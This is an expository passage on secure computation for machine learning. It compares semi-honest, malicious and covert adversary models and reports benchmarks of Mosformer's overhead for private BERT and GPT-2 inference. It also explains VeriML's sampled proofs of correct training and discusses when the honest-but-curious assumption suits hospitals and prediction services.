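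An exercise in Heath's *CS 598DH Secure Computation* shows an odd consequence of the freedom to change inputs. Suppose a hospital holds a bit *x*, which is 1 if a patient has a rare mutation, and a company holds a bit *y*, which is 1 if it is recruiting patients with that mutation. The company should learn *x* AND *y*, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, and the hospital should learn nothing. In the proposed protocol, the hospital sends *x* to the company.

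This protocol is not secure against an honest-but-curious company. If the company's input *y* is 0, the result is 0 whether or not the patient has the mutation, so the company is not entitled to learn the patient's input *x*. But its view contains *x*, which a simulator given only *y* = 0 and the result 0 would have to guess.

The same protocol is secure against a malicious company. The company's simulator can send the trusted party *y* = 1, receive *x* AND 1, which equals *x*, and put this in the fake view. The real protocol therefore gives a malicious company only what it could have obtained by lying to the trusted party. A malicious hospital receives no messages, so it learns nothing.

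The proof works because only the company receives a result. If the hospital received one too, the simulator's false input could change the hospital's result from 0 to 1, and a test of all the outputs would detect the difference.

*A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security* (Hazay and Lindell, 2010) repairs the mismatch by letting a semi-honest adversary change its input as well. Malicious security then implies semi-honest security, but the AND protocol satisfies both definitions even though a company that never lies would still see mutations it has no right to see. The original definition is more useful for hospitals that want protection from a truthful but curious company.

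### The price of malicious security

General methods called compilers can turn a protocol that is secure against semi-honest parties into one that is secure against malicious parties. In the classic approach, each party commits to its input and random choices, then proves, without revealing them, that every message it sends follows from them. Faster designs exploit the structure of a particular protocol. With replicated secret sharing among three servers, for example, two servers hold each piece of a secret. If one of them sends the third server a false piece, the other can expose the error by sending its own copy.

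In *Mosformer*, Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) used this kind of redundancy to run language models on three servers, one of which may be malicious. They also built a semi-honest version by removing the checks. Each server had a 16-core AMD processor and 128 GB of memory, and a fast local network connected them.

| Model and input | One corrupted server | Preparation | Prediction | Data exchanged in total |
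|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 128 tokens | Semi-honest | 323 s | 20 s | 41.6 GB |
| BERT-base, 128 tokens | Malicious | 548 s | 59 s | 72.0 GB |
| GPT-2, 64 tokens | Semi-honest | 160 s | 10 s | 20.6 GB |
| GPT-2, 64 tokens | Malicious | 274 s | 39 s | 36.7 GB |

With the checks, prediction takes three to four times as long once preparation is done. Including preparation, the whole computation takes about 1.8 times as long. The malicious version of Mosformer is faster than several semi-honest systems, as Cheng and colleagues stress, but only in the prediction phase. BumbleBee, a semi-honest two-party system, needed no preparation and finished the BERT task in 185 seconds on the same machines, while the malicious version of Mosformer took 607 seconds including preparation.

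Comparisons between separately designed systems rarely isolate the overhead of malicious security. Das and colleagues found that 1,422 of the 1,891 possible pairs in their survey differed in the adversary or in how the parties were arranged. Mosformer's two versions are a much better guide to this overhead, at least for three servers. It may grow faster in other designs. *SMASH* (2026) attributes earlier malicious frameworks' "performance collapse" on large models mainly to quadratic growth in the communication for non-linear steps and to high-overhead conversions between types of shares.

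Protection against servers that depart from the protocol does not remove the need for separate trust domains, since any two of Mosformer's servers can read everything if they collude.

### Cheating with a known chance of getting caught

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) proposed a more efficient compromise for parties that would cheat unless they were likely to get caught. Its definition guarantees that the honest parties detect any successful form of cheating with at least a stated probability, called the deterrence factor.

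Their protocol applies this to garbled circuits. A dishonest sender could garble a different function, for example one that returns the clinic's scan. The sender therefore has to prepare several circuits, and the receiver picks all but one at random and opens them for inspection. If there are three circuits and one is false, the receiver finds it with a probability of 2/3. The sender could also corrupt one of the two strings for a single input bit, so that the receiver's complaint would reveal the bit. To prevent this, the receiver splits each bit into random shares. With ℓ circuits and *m* shares per bit, the deterrence factor is

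(1 − 1/ℓ) · (1 − 2^(1−*m*)).

With three circuits and three shares, the probability of catching a cheating party is 1/2, and with ten of each it is about 0.9. At the time, one of the best protocols with full malicious security needed a repetition parameter of at least 680, although its designers conjectured that 160 would be enough.

The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on what a cheater keeps after getting caught. In one version of the definition, the cheater obtains the honest parties' inputs even if caught, while in a stronger version the cheater obtains them only if nobody notices. If the data is worth $1 million to the cheater and the deterrence factor is 1/2, the penalty has to exceed $2 million in the weaker version and $1 million in the stronger one to make cheating unprofitable. At a factor of 0.9, the thresholds fall to about $1.1 million and $111,000.

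The penalties against collusion in an earlier section depended on a guess about how often anyone discovers it, whereas here the protocol fixes the probability of detection. But the hospitals also need evidence that would convince a court or a regulator, and *SONNI* shows that a failed test does not always provide it. The weaker version is a poor choice for patient records, because a fine doesn't make leaked records secret again. It suits model weights better, since the company will eventually replace them.

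### Proofs of correct computation

A server can also prove that it ran the agreed program. *VeriML* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2019) addresses the case of a cloud provider that charges for 10,000 training steps but runs only 1,000. Proving the whole training run would take too much computation, so the provider commits to the steps and the customer then picks some at random. The provider must give a short cryptographic proof that it computed these steps correctly and that they belong to the run it committed to.

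If the provider faked a fraction *q* of the steps, *k* random checks would catch it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. A provider that skipped 90% of the work would have a 99.9% chance of failing at least one of three checks. If it faked 1% of the steps, the customer would need about 300 checks for a 95% chance of detection. If it altered just one step in 10,000, those 300 checks would find it only 3% of the time. Sampling can therefore catch a provider that skips much of the work, but will probably miss one that needs only one false step.

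Zhao and colleagues assume that the provider is "malicious but rational" and cheats only for economic gain. In their system, the customer uploads the training data in readable form, so the provider can see it. Correctness and secrecy need separate protection, although protecting one can help protect the other. In *SONNI*'s setting, a proof that the returned ciphertext contained the model's answer would stop the provider from substituting weights, whereas hidden tests only make substitution risky. The provider would have to produce a proof for every query, on top of an already slow encrypted computation.

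### Where the honest-but-curious assumption fits

The best argument for the semi-honest assumption is still the case where someone steals logs after the protocol has run. The thief can't change messages that were already sent, so semi-honest security is enough if the logs come from only one trust domain.

Contracts and audits also support the assumption that a provider follows the protocol. Somebody at an established provider usually has to change the software to deviate from it. The change may leave traces in the code history, and colleagues may have to keep quiet about it. A hospital can ask for outside audits of the program and its updates, or use enclave attestation to check which program is running. These measures make it harder to run a modified server for years than to read a few logs.

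Contracts and audits are much weaker protection against an intruder who can change the software, or an administrator who needs to swap only one ciphertext. A contract does little to deter tampering that nobody can see, such as a shifted share in Delphi or substituted weights under two layers of encryption. An audit of the official program doesn't help if another program produced the message. Aumann and Lindell consider semi-honest security suitable only where the parties essentially trust one another and worry mainly about accidental leaks.

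The honest-but-curious assumption fits quite well when three hospitals train together under a contract. They know each other's staff, and their main risks are stolen logs and curious employees. Semi-honest secure aggregation is reasonable for them if they also check the coordinator's model, which takes very little computation. If the coordinator belongs to a company that would profit from their records, full malicious security is worth a slowdown of two or even four times, because training runs are rare and a leak can't be undone.

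The honest-but-curious assumption fits a public prediction service badly. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that such a service has one server but many clients, with different motives and often no verified identity. A company that runs its own server should therefore use a protocol such as CRISP, which treats the server as semi-honest and the clients as malicious. If the company rents the server, an administrator at the hosting provider can also be a client, so the protocol has to protect against a dishonest server as well.

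The Distributed Aggregation Protocol, which can compute statistics from millions of phones, is already designed to protect privacy against a malicious server, and its computation is simple enough to keep the overhead low. Large language models require far more computation. Das and colleagues found no conventional cryptographic system that had run a model with more than 13 billion weights, even among those that assume semi-honest parties. For larger models, a hospital that expects active cheating has to rely on enclaves or keep the data on its own machines.
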